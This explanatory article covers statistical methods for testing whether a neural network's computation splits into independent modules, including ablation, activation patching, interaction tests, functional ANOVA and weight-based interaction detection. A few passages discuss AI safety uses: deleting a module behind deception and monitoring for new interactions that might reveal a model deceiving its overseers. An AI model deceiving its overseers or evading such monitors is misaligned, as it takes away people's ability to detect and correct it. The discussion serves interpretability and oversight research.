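# Statistical tests for whether a neural network's computation splits into independent modules

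## What it means to say that a network has separate modules

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training tunes until the network does its task well. Modularity is the degree to which a trained network's computation divides into parts that work largely independently of one another. Engineers build some networks out of separate parts on purpose. Training alone might also produce parts with separate jobs in networks that weren't designed that way, such as the large language models behind chatbots, but this is harder to determine.

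A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can alter on its own, from a single neuron to a whole layer. A module is a group of components claimed to carry out one function largely independently of the rest. Such claims matter to people who audit AI systems. If a network had a separate module for refusing harmful requests, an auditor could inspect, delete or protect that module without altering the rest of the network.

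Networks do not come with labelled modules. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the obvious units are poor candidates. Single neurons and larger units often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. A tester therefore has to consider less obvious candidates too, such as a subspace, which is a set of directions usually spread over many neurons.

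### How a transformer computes its output

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For example, the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan et al., *PatchLens*, 2026). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation, and the series of activations across layers at one position is the residual stream.

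*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through it. The layers are of two kinds, attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from the stream at one position to the stream at another, and only from earlier text to later text. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It passes the stream through a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.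 A further step turns the logits into probabilities.

A transformer's layers add their outputs to a shared residual stream, which allows separate modules but doesn't guarantee them. Each later layer computes its own contribution nonlinearly from the sum so far, so removing an early head changes what later layers add. Two heads can avoid interfering with each other by writing to separate subspaces of the stream. The stream has room for this, since a head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds or even tens of thousands.

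Experiments need a numerical measure of the model's behaviour. In one widely studied task, the model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary". The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is called the logit margin, or logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives, partly because it shows effects too small to change the model's top answer. The choice of scale matters because two effects can be additive in logits but not in probabilities.

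### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. The crudest replacement is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the component's average output slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Both replacements disturb all the information the component carries. For example, an activation in the middle of "The Colosseum is in" may reflect both the landmark's identity and the fact that the sentence is in English, and ablation removes both.

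Activation patching is more selective. To find where a model handles the landmark, an experimenter runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved version. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for each layer shows which layers carry that information. Using the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source would instead identify the parts that track the language.

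Patching can run in either direction. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the normal run shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour, while copying them from the normal run into the altered one shows which parts are enough to restore it. The two experiments can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that any result applies only to the kind of prompts tested.

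### Four claims behind one word

Of modularity, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, wrote that "everyone agrees that it's important, but nobody can say exactly what it means". At least four different claims hide behind the word:

- Additive: the output is a constant plus one contribution from each part, with no interaction between them.
- Statistically independent: across inputs, the activity or performance of one part gives no information about that of the other.
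- Structural: the two functions use different components. A related version, from graph theory, requires dense connections inside each group of components and sparse ones between groups.
- Selective: damage to one part impairs its own function and spares the other's.

Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose two parts each output +1 or −1 at random, independently of each other, and the network's output is their product. The parts are statistically independent, but the output is pure interaction, because changing one part from −1 to +1 raises the product if the other part is +1 and lowers it if the other is −1. If the output is instead the sum of the two parts, and the parts always take the same value, the output is additive even though the parts are completely dependent.

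The selective claim can hold even when the structural claim fails for neurons. Suppose function A needs a quantity *a*, function B needs a quantity *b*, and a network stores *a* + *b* in one neuron and *a* − *b* in another. Later layers recover *a* as half the sum of the neurons and *b* as half their difference. Both functions use both neurons, so the structural claim fails for neurons. If an experimenter sets the first neuron to zero, the recovered values become (*a* − *b*)/2 and (*b* − *a*)/2, and both functions break. But if the experimenter instead removes the direction along which the two neurons rise and fall together, the neurons hold *b* and −*b*, so *a* is lost and *b* is intact. Removing the direction along which one neuron rises as the other falls eliminates *b* and leaves *a* intact.

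Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this pattern in small trained networks. They trained recurrent networks, which process input step by step, on 11 tasks from cognitive psychology. They compared two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They scored how far ablation could damage each task while sparing the other. In networks with one common type of neuron (tanh), removing the most specialised neurons scored 0.00. Removing subspaces found by rotating the activations scored 0.37, and a looser kind of transformation raised that to 0.47. Networks with another type of neuron (softplus) scored 0.59 without rotation. The tasks were therefore partly separated in the tanh networks, but testing only neurons would have missed this.

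Conversely, a network can be structurally modular even though its modules specialise only weakly. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two groups of 25 neurons and showed each group a different handwritten digit. To solve the task, each group needed only one bit from the other, indicating whether the other's digit was odd or even. They varied the fraction *p* of possible connections between the groups. A standard graph score for structural modularity, Q, equals (1 − *p*)/(2(1 + *p*)) in this design, so it runs from 0 with full cross-connection to 0.5 with none. Even with Q above 0.4, which means fewer than about 11% of the possible cross-connections, the groups specialised only weakly on their own digits. In the 2021 version, which used larger groups, two of three measures of specialisation began to rise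 only once Q passed 0.49.

These are toy networks, and the thresholds may not carry over to larger ones. But a toy network is enough of a counterexample to show that visible clusters in a wiring diagram do not establish separate functions. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) makes the same criticism of studies that define modules by connectivity or by patterns of activity.

### The four-run test

The additive claim is the simplest to test. The test needs two candidate parts, A and B, and four runs of the model on the same input. Suppose the runs give the following logit margins.

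| Run | Logit margin | Loss compared with the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | – |
| Without A | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Without B | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Without A and B | 0.4 | 2.6 |

If the parts were additive, removing both would lower the margin by 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8, to 1.2, but it actually lowers the margin by 2.6. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, 2.6 − 1.8 = +0.8. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and sign for pairs of attention heads, and also describes the interaction as the change in one part's effect once the other part is gone. Here, removing A lowers the margin by 1.0 when B is present and by 1.8 (from 2.2 to 0.4) when B is gone, which is again a difference of 0.8.

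A positive value therefore means that each part matters more when the other is missing. One common reason is self-repair, where one component makes up for the removal of another. A negative value means that each part matters less when the other is missing. If the last run had given 1.9, the joint loss would be 1.1 and the interaction −0.7. Parts that work in series can produce a negative value because if B only passes on what A supplies, B has little left to contribute once A is removed.

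Vaidvanathan and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on the John-and-Mary task. Some of the model's heads detect that "John" appears twice, and later heads use that information to steer the model away from "John". The researchers paired heads from the first group with heads from the second, and all 36 pairs had negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503.

The sign of an interaction does not identify the mechanism by itself. The same steering heads had positive interactions with two heads that push the model towards the wrong name. Without one of the steering heads, the harm done by one of those two heads fell by about half, from 1.25 to 0.62 logits, so this was not a case of backup.

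The four runs also do not test the selective claim, because they measure only one behaviour. Two parts could have perfectly additive effects on the name task even if each also supports arithmetic. To test selectivity, the experimenter has to measure a second behaviour in the same runs.

### Null hypotheses and p-values

An interaction of +0.8 on one prompt could be specific to that prompt, so a tester repeats the four runs on many prompts. Suppose ten unrelated prompts give nine positive interactions and one negative. A null hypothesis is an assumption, usually of no effect, that the tester tests against the data. Here it could be that positive and negative interactions are equally likely. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as its observed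 value if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. Under this null hypothesis, the signs behave like ten fair coin tosses, which split nine to one or more unevenly in 22 of their 1,024 possible outcomes, so the p-value is about 0.02. By a convention described in *On p-Values and Statistical Significance* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023), a tester rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

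The p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, including that the ten prompts are independent. If they are ten rewordings of one sentence, the p-value can be tiny even when the null hypothesis is not false in any interesting way.

Large p-values cause more trouble in this field, because a claim of modularity is usually a claim that some effect is absent. Suppose six of the ten prompts had shown a positive interaction and four a negative one. The p-value would be about 0.75, but this would not show that A and B do not interact. If seven in ten of all prompts had a positive interaction, a sample of ten would still contain six or fewer about 35% of the time, so ten prompts are too few to distinguish that case from no interaction. Greenland and colleagues count it as a common error to treat a large p-value as evidence for the null hypothesis. Showing that an effect is absent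 requires a different kind of test, with a margin fixed in advance.

### Why separate modules would matter for safety

Sharkey and colleagues say the goals of research on network internals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and modifying the mechanisms responsible. Both would be easier if the relevant mechanisms were in one place. But an inspector who finds one part harmless also needs to know that the rest of the network cannot change what that part does. In the four-run example, the inspector would measure A's effect as 1.0 with B working and 1.8 with B disabled, so neither number describes A alone.

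AI safety researchers have debated on their discussion forums whether ordinary training produces modules without being designed to, which they call emergent modularity. Those who are hopeful draw an analogy with the brain, where neuroscientists have linked skills such as language to particular regions. If trained networks resemble brains in this respect, developers might find the region behind deception, or behind goal-directed behaviour in general, and set its weights to zero. This would probably damage useful abilities too, so the proposal is to retrain the network afterwards in the hope of restoring only those abilities. A variant, which its proposer called highly speculative, is to train models to misbehave in limited ways so that a module for misbehaviour forms, which developers can then remove.

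Other participants doubted the comparison with brains. Nearby neurons in a brain communicate faster and with fewer resources than distant ones, which favours local clusters. A standard network layer lacks that pressure because all its connections take the same time and resources. One programmer objected with an example from software, a function in a widely used database that runs to more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. It works well after some twenty years of optimisation, yet has no clear internal boundaries. On this view, training reuses whatever is available, as programmers do when they patch old code. One reply was that the two sides probably meant different things by "modular". Another worry was that training a whole system together would let information about goals leak into the parts that plan, blurring any boundaries between them.

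The reply about definitions seems right, but it also weakens the hopeful case. The plan to delete a dangerous module depends on the module being selective and remaining so after the retraining. But much of the evidence offered for emergent modularity concerned clusters of connections, which are structural. Béna and Goodman's networks show that structural modularity can imply little about selectivity.

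### What a testable claim has to name

"Refusal is a separate module" is too vague to test. A claim that an experiment could contradict names five things:

- the components, whether these are heads, neurons, weights or a subspace, and how the claimant chose them;
- the behaviour measure, including its scale, and a second measure for whatever the damage should spare;
- the inputs, since the result will not extend beyond prompts of that kind;
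- the intervention, because replacement with zero, with an average and with a value from another prompt are different experiments;
- the tolerance, meaning the largest side effect or interaction that still counts as none.

For example, replacing the outputs of six named attention heads with their averages over ordinary requests lowers the logit margin for refusal by at least 1.0 on a fixed set of 500 harmful requests. The same replacement changes the margin for the correct answer on 500 arithmetic questions by less than 0.1.

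## Splitting a function into main effects and interactions

The four-run test compares two parts, each either present or absent. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) extends the same subtraction to any number of inputs with any range of values. It splits a function into a constant, main effects and interactions, and gives each main effect and interaction a share of the output's variance. The inputs might be the words that fill the gaps in a prompt template, or switches that turn parts of a prompt on and off.

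### The expansion

For two inputs the expansion is

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂)

where *f*₀ is a constant, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are main effects and *f*₁₂ is the interaction. Three inputs give three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. The number of terms doubles with each further input, so ten inputs give 1,024.

Nothing so far determines what the terms are. A tester could set both main effects to zero and put everything into *f*₁₂. *Functional Decomposition*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives an example that adds the number of shoes the reader owns to a main effect and subtracts it from the highest-order interaction. In both cases, the terms still add up to the function.

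The usual remedy is to require every term except the constant to average to zero over each of its own inputs, whatever the values of the others. According to *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023), Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1948 that this condition makes the expansion unique if the inputs are independent and the output has finite variance. The terms can then be calculated from averages. The constant is the average output. The main effect of *x*₁ is the average output at a given value of *x*₁, minus the constant. The interaction of a pair is the average output at a given pair of values, minus the constant and both main effects. Higher-order terms follow the same pattern.

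One example is *f* = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂, where the inputs are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *f* |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

The output averages 0 overall, 2 when *x*₁ is +1 and −2 when *x*₁ is −1, so the main effect of *x*₁ is 2*x*₁. Similarly, the main effect of *x*₂ is *x*₂, which leaves 2*x*₁*x*₂ as the interaction. Because the inputs are independent, the three terms are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the output, 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. The variance shares, which statisticians call Sobol indices, are therefore 4/9 for *x*₁, 1/9 for *x*₂ and 4/9 for the interaction.

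These shares depend on how the inputs are distributed as well as on the function. If *x*₂ were +1 in 90% of cases, the same formula would give shares of about 88%, 2% and 10%. Because *x*₂ would hardly vary, most of the product term would act as an extra main effect of *x*₁. A small interaction share can therefore arise simply because the test prompts rarely varied one of the inputs.

### Testing whether two groups of inputs add up

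Suppose a prompt template has four inputs: the topic and politeness of a request, and the language and length of the text before it. Someone claims that the logit margin for refusal is a sum of two functions, one of the request and one of the preceding text. The expansion has 16 terms. One is the constant, three involve only the request, and three involve only the preceding text. The other nine, which are four pairs, four triples and the four-way term, involve both groups. The claim is that all nine are zero, while interactions within a group can take any value.

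Checking only the four pairs would not be enough. If three inputs are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, their product has no main effects and no pairwise interactions, yet changing any one of them flips the sign of the output.

A tester can measure all nine terms at once without computing any of them. Draw two prompts at random, one with request *a* and preceding text *b*, the other with *a*′ and *b*′. Then run these two and the two prompts with the halves swapped, and compute

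*D* = *f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*a*′, *b*) − *f*(*a*, *b*′) + *f*(*a*′, *b*′).

If the effects of the two groups add, *D* is always zero. If the groups vary independently, the combined variance of the cross-terms equals the average of *D*² divided by 4. In the worked example, with *x*₁ and *x*₂ as the two groups, *D* is 8 or −8 in a quarter of draws and zero otherwise. The average of *D*² is therefore 16, which gives the interaction variance of 4 found above. A claim of additivity can then include a tolerance, such as a cross-term share of at most 1%.

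### The H-statistic

A widely used measure for a single pair of inputs is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built from partial dependence. To find the partial dependence on input 1 at some value, a tester sets input 1 to that value in every row of a data set, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the model's outputs. The partial dependence on a pair fixes both inputs. After shifting each of these functions to average zero, the tester computes

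*H*² = Σ[*F*₁₂ − *F*₁ − *F*₂]² / Σ*F*₁₂²

with both sums over the rows of the data. The result is the fraction of the pair's joint effect that their separate effects leave unexplained. In the worked example it is 4/9.

*H*² is relative to the pair's own effect, so a pair of inputs that hardly affects the output can still have a high *H*² if that small effect is mostly interaction. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation of the whole output instead when only influential interactions matter. In another chapter, *Feature Interaction*, Molnar warns that estimates can exceed 1, that correlated inputs can inflate them, and that computing *H*² for one pair can take up to 2*n*² model runs for *n* rows, or two million for 1,000 prompts.

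Estimates of *H* are rarely exactly zero, so Friedman and Popescu made a reference distribution to compare them with. They fitted a purely additive model to the training data and added to each of its predictions the error from a randomly chosen row. This produced an artificial data set with realistic noise but no interactions in the underlying relationship. They then trained a full model on it the same way as the original and computed *H* again. Repeating this shows what values of *H* arise by chance. They tested the method on simulated data with 5,000 rows and 100 inputs, of which only eight mattered. Using ten artificial data sets, they recovered the two-way and three-way interactions they had built in and found no evidence of others.

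That procedure tests whether the relationship behind the data contains an interaction, since a model can pick up accidental ones in training. An auditor of a finished network wants to know which interactions the network itself contains, including accidental ones, because they also affect its behaviour. The main uncertainty then comes from which prompts the auditor happened to sample. The auditor can address this by repeating the estimate on fresh prompts, without retraining a large model many times.

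### Inputs that are on or off

When every input is either on or off, researchers use two main expansions, Möbius and Fourier. Write *v*(*S*) for the output when the inputs in the set *S* are on and the rest are off. The Möbius expansion starts from the output with everything off. For two inputs, as *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) sets out, the coefficient of input 1 is *v*(1) − *v*(none), and the coefficient of the pair is *v*(1, 2) − *v*(1) − *v*(2) + *v*(none). In general

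*m*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*), summed over all subsets *T* of *S*

where |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. Adding up the coefficients of all subsets of *S* gives back *v*(*S*).

The Fourier expansion, also called the Walsh expansion, starts from the average output over all combinations of inputs. To get the coefficient of *S*, multiply each output by +1 if an even number of the inputs in *S* are on and by −1 if an odd number are, then average the results. If each input is on half the time, independently, the expansion is functional ANOVA in another notation, and the square of each coefficient is the variance of its term. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, link the two expansions by showing that the Fourier coefficient of *S* is (−1)^|*S*| times the sum of *m*(*K*)/2^|*K*| over all sets *K* that contain *S*.

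The worked example, with +1 as on and −1 as off, shows how different the two can look.

| Inputs | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | – |
| *x*₁ | 0 | −2 | 4/9 |
| *x*₂ | −2 | −1 | 1/9 |
| Both | 8 | 2 | 4/9 |

The Möbius coefficient of *x*₁ is zero because switching *x*₁ on has no effect while *x*₂ is off, even though *x*₁ has the larger main effect on average. (The single-input Fourier coefficients are negative only because this convention multiplies by −1 when an input is on.) A logical AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are on, has a single non-zero Möbius coefficient, so it looks like pure interaction, but in functional ANOVA main effects account for two-thirds of its variance. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that AND and OR have interactions of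 the same size and differ only in the sign of the interaction and in the constant.

The Möbius expansion suits questions about a baseline with everything removed, while the Fourier expansion suits questions about typical combinations. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses the Möbius expansion on language models by masking parts of the input. Computing either expansion in full requires the model's output for every combination of inputs, which means 1,048,576 runs for 20 inputs. Longer prompts therefore require fast search methods that assume only a few interactions matter.

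### The choice of scale

Effects that are additive on one output scale can interact on another. Suppose a four-run test gives logit margins of 4 for the intact model, 2 without A, 2 without B and 0 without either. Each removal alone lowers the margin by 2 and the joint removal lowers it by 4, so the interaction is zero. The function 1/(1 + e^(−margin)) converts each margin into the probability of the right answer over the wrong one, giving 0.982, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.5. Each removal alone lowers the probability by 0.101 and the joint removal lowers it by 0.482, so the interaction is about 0.28.

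This happens because the probability curve is nearly flat close to 1, so the first removal barely changes the probability. A tester who looked only at probabilities might conclude that A and B back each other up, although each adds 2 logits whether or not the other is present.

A change of scale can also remove an interaction. Lengerich and colleagues give the example of the product *X*₁*X*₂, which has an interaction, but its logarithm, log *X*₁ + log *X*₂, has none. Logits are usually the better scale for claims about a network's parts, because the layers add their outputs before the final conversion to probabilities. Probabilities are more relevant to how often a model will refuse. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

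Some interactions remain under every change of scale that keeps the outputs in the same order. In the worked example, raising *x*₂ from −1 to +1 lowers the output from −1 to −3 when *x*₁ is −1, but raises it from −1 to 5 when *x*₁ is +1. Such a change of scale cannot turn a fall into a rise, so a reversal like this is better evidence of an interaction than a difference in size alone.

Whether a function has interactions also depends on the coordinates used for its inputs. The product *x*₁*x*₂ equals (*x*₁ + *x*₂)²/4 − (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/4, so it is additive in the sum and difference of the inputs. Ba's *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* studies functions whose expansions have few terms only after a change of coordinates like this one. Someone testing a neural network for modules also has to choose coordinates, by deciding whether to analyze single neurons or subspaces.

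### Dependent inputs

Words in ordinary text depend on one another, and when inputs are dependent, the zero-mean conditions no longer determine a unique split. In the extreme case where *x*₁ and *x*₂ always take the same value, the function in the worked example outputs only 5 or −1. Both 2 + 3*x*₁ and 2 + 3*x*₂ then fit equally well, so no amount of such data can show which input matters.

Partial dependence shuffles the inputs, which breaks the link between them but creates combinations that rarely or never occur. Hooker argued in a 2007 paper that common diagnostics can put too much weight on a function's behaviour in these improbable regions. His generalised functional ANOVA fits all the terms together and weights each combination of inputs by its probability. It requires each term to be uncorrelated with any function of a smaller set of its own inputs, but allows the two main effects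 to be correlated with each other.

Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ agree in 75% of cases. The example function then splits into a constant of 1, main effects 2*x*₁ and *x*₂, and an interaction 2*x*₁*x*₂ − 1. The variances of the last three terms are 4, 1 and 3, which sum to 8, but the variance of the output is 10. The remaining 2 comes from the correlation between the main effects and belongs to neither input alone. The indices in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) divide it up by adding to each term's variance its covariance with the other terms, which gives the three terms shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 of the output variance. If the inputs instead disagreed in 75% of cases, the share of *x*₂ would be zero even though the output depends on it, so a zero share is not evidence that an input has no effect when the inputs are dependent.

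Lengerich and colleagues studied fitted models whose tables of main effects and interactions mix the two. Their method, purification, subtracts the weighted average of each row of an interaction table from that row and adds it to the matching main effect. It does the same for the columns, and repeats until every average is zero. This does not change the model's predictions. In a model of Californian house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude had put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this. In a model of COMPAS, a system that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, the choice of weights for the averages changed the size of some main effects and occasionally their sign.

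Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that a function of dependent inputs has a unique split if no set of inputs exactly determines another and the remaining dependence is not too strong. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes calculating this split as a difficult and open problem. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA in Closed-Form*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues give an explicit solution for continuous inputs, but words are discrete. The simplest way to avoid the problem of dependence is to write a prompt template and vary its inputs independently. The result then applies to the template, including any combinations that people would seldom write.

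### Splitting a language model's hidden activations

Arora, Liu and colleagues used a template of this kind in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026). In one prompt, a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, which is the same length of time as between May 13 and a month that the model has to supply. If the three given months are A, B and C, the answer is C plus the gap between A and B, which here is July. The gap itself is never given in the prompt. The researchers used all 1,728 combinations of three months, in ten versions with different names, nouns and dates.

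The decomposition applies to the whole activation vector at the last token in each layer, rather than to a single output number. Each vector is exactly the sum of an average vector, three main effects, three pairwise interactions (AB, BC and CA) and one three-way interaction (ABC). The main effects cannot represent the gap because it depends on A and B together. The answer depends on all three months, so the pairwise terms cannot represent it either.

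Most of the detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers. Without intervention, it ranked the right month first on 62.2% of prompts and in its top three on 85.4%, compared with 25% for three months chosen at random. The researchers subtracted one interaction term from the last token's activation at one layer and let the model continue. Removing AB lowered top-three accuracy most at layers 15 to 17. Removing ABC lowered it sharply after layer 17. Removing BC or CA made little difference at any layer.

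The reverse experiment replaced the activation with the average plus a single interaction term. The average plus AB preserved accuracy until about layer 17. After that, the average plus ABC did better than the intact model, perhaps because the discarded terms had been interfering with the answer. Removing AB at layer 15 also prevented the usual growth of ABC at layer 18, so the model builds ABC from AB.

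The researchers repeated the work on six more base models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They also repeated it with weekdays, musical notes and, for the Llama models, hours. Before any intervention, the seven models' first-choice accuracy on these other tasks ranged from 67.5% to 89.5%. AB always mattered at earlier layers than ABC, although in the Gemma models the change from AB to ABC was spread over several layers.

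An interaction can be orderly and easy to find in the activations without contributing to the answer. The BC and CA interactions both had a clear pattern that followed the gaps between the months, but the model could answer without them. Pairwise patterns also appeared when months merely occurred together in a prompt, as in a list of dates, and there was no gap to work out.

The AB term is not a module either. To subtract it, the experimenter has to look up the vector for the pair of months in the prompt, so there is no fixed part of the network to delete. The terms are uncorrelated on average over the prompts, but they may still share subspaces. The experiment locates the layers where the model relies on combined information. It needs every combination of inputs, so adding a fourth month would raise the number of prompts per version from 1,728 to 20,736.

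### Flagging new interactions

In a forum post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris propose attributing a model's behaviour to interactions between parts as well as to single parts. They point out that anyone who tests one part at a time is assuming that the interactions are zero. For example, replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word will not stop a classifier from labelling the sentence as French, so testing the words one by one would suggest that none of them matters.

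One proposal for safety is to measure interactions on data that people have supervised thoroughly, then look for new ones once the model is in use. A new interaction would be a different kind of change from a slightly larger main effect, which might be harmless. For example, a model deceiving its overseers might show an unexpected interaction between components involved in reasoning about what the overseers will see.

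MacLeod and colleagues call this a potentially promising direction but report no trial of it. A monitor would need fixed reference data, because changing the inputs can by itself change the interaction shares, as it did in the worked example, where the share fell from 44% to 10%. Harmless new combinations of inputs will also produce new interactions, so a warning means little until someone has measured how often ordinary new data triggers one. The post also describes a check that needs less computation, which extends the four-run test to several heads at once. A result of zero can mean that there are no interactions or, as the post notes, that they cancel out.

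### Networks that compute the same function

An expansion over inputs describes the function that a network computes, but two networks can compute the same function with different internal parts. Suppose two networks each compute *x*₁ + *x*₂, with inputs of +1 or −1, by adding the outputs of two units. In the first network, the units output *x*₁ and *x*₂. In the second, they output *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂ and −*x*₁*x*₂. The totals are identical for every input, so the variance shares, the H-statistic and both on/off expansions are the same for both networks and show no interaction.

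Deleting the second unit distinguishes the two cases. The first network then outputs *x*₁ and the second outputs *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂, in which a third of the variance comes from the interaction. Friedman and Popescu noticed the same kind of cancellation in their models, which are sums of many simple rules. Rules that each combine several inputs can add up to a function with little or no interaction. They concluded that a search for interactions should examine the whole function rather than its pieces. A claim about modules, however, is about the pieces, so a tester has to intervene on them directly.

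## Finding interactions when there are too many to test

Intervening directly on a network's parts takes a lot of computation when there are many of them. If *n* parts can each be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Running the four-run test on every pair requires 10,441 versions of the model (one intact, 144 with one head missing and 10,296 with two missing), and each version has to process every test prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs.

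Researchers developed most of the shortcuts to find interactions among a model's inputs, such as the words in a prompt. The shortcuts that only require turning components on or off also work on attention heads.

### Reading the weights

One shortcut examines the network's weights instead of running it on altered inputs. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, start from a fact about feedforward networks, in which each layer feeds only the next. Two inputs can interact only if both have a path to the same hidden unit, meaning a neuron between the inputs and the output. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, gives a set of inputs *S* the score

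*ω*(*S*) = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ × (smallest |*w*ᵢⱼ| among the inputs *j* in *S*)

where the sum runs over the units in the first hidden layer and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from input *j* to unit *i*. The factor *z*ᵢ estimates the unit's influence on the output. To find it, the method multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, then adds up the products. Using the smallest weight makes a unit contribute nothing if any input in the set has no connection to it.

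The method can score every pair this way. For larger sets, it ranks each unit's inputs by weight and limits the candidates to the top two, the top three and so on, which avoids searching all 2ⁿ subsets. Training the network takes the most computing time. On ten test formulas with ten inputs each, an interacting pair outscored a non-interacting one 92% of the time on average, compared with 76% for the H-statistic and 87% for a much slower method based on regression trees.

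A strong path can still exist without an interaction. Let ReLU(*t*) equal *t* when *t* is positive and zero otherwise, and suppose a network computes

ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(−*x*₁ − *x*₂).

Both hidden units receive both inputs with weights of size 1, so the pair scores 2. But the output is always *x*₁ + *x*₂, which has no interaction, because the two units' nonlinearities cancel. The score doesn't reflect this cancellation because it uses absolute weights.

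Tsang and colleagues had a related problem. Their networks sometimes used shared units to represent main effects, so they added a small separate network for each input to capture these effects. This raised the success rate on one formula from 85% to 99.6% but lowered it on another from 98% to 70%. On the second formula, the small networks had approximated a real three-way interaction with three curves, one for each input.

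*Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed another way to read the weights, called Persistence Interaction Detection (PID). It starts with only the strongest connection and adds the others in order of strength. A set of inputs is "born" when it becomes connected to the output without any other input, and "dies" when another input joins it. The score is the difference between the connection strengths at birth and death. Because a set can be absorbed before it forms, PID repeats the process for individual neurons. Small changes to the weights have little effect on the score, but it still measures connection rather than function, so the pair in the cancelling example is born at the highest possible strength.

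Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. In a feedforward network, an interaction requires a shared path, but trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so few interactions can be ruled out this way. Transformers add another difficulty because attention recomputes how strongly one position affects another for each prompt.

### Derivatives and contrasts

Two methods from 2020 examine the function instead of the weights. Integrated Hessians adds up second derivatives along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. These derivatives measure how the effect of one input changes as another changes. In ReLU networks they are zero almost everywhere, so the method needs a smoothed version of the network. Archipelago runs the four-run test on each pair twice, once with all other inputs at their actual values and once with them at the baseline, and averages the squared results. The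 number of runs still grows with the square of the number of inputs, and Archipelago can miss an interaction that appears only when some of the other inputs are at their actual values and the rest are at the baseline.

A newer proposal, from Erramilli's *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), is to measure many second derivatives at once using Hessian-vector products. Each Hessian-vector product gives the change in every component's gradient when the activations move slightly in a chosen direction. If that direction involves many components, one measurement returns weighted sums of many pairwise interactions. Ordinary gradients cannot replace these measurements because they can miss interactions. For example, if the output is the product of two components and both are at zero, each has a gradient of zero even though they interact.

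Derivatives describe very small changes, but removing a component is a large one. In a small transformer, Erramilli found that gradients explained 94% of the variance in the effects of moderate interventions and 82% for larger ones. Multiplying all the predictions by one fitted factor raised the 82% to 96%. But rescaling cannot add an interaction to an additive prediction, so a tester who suspects one has to include products of components in the predictive model.

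### Changing several components in each run

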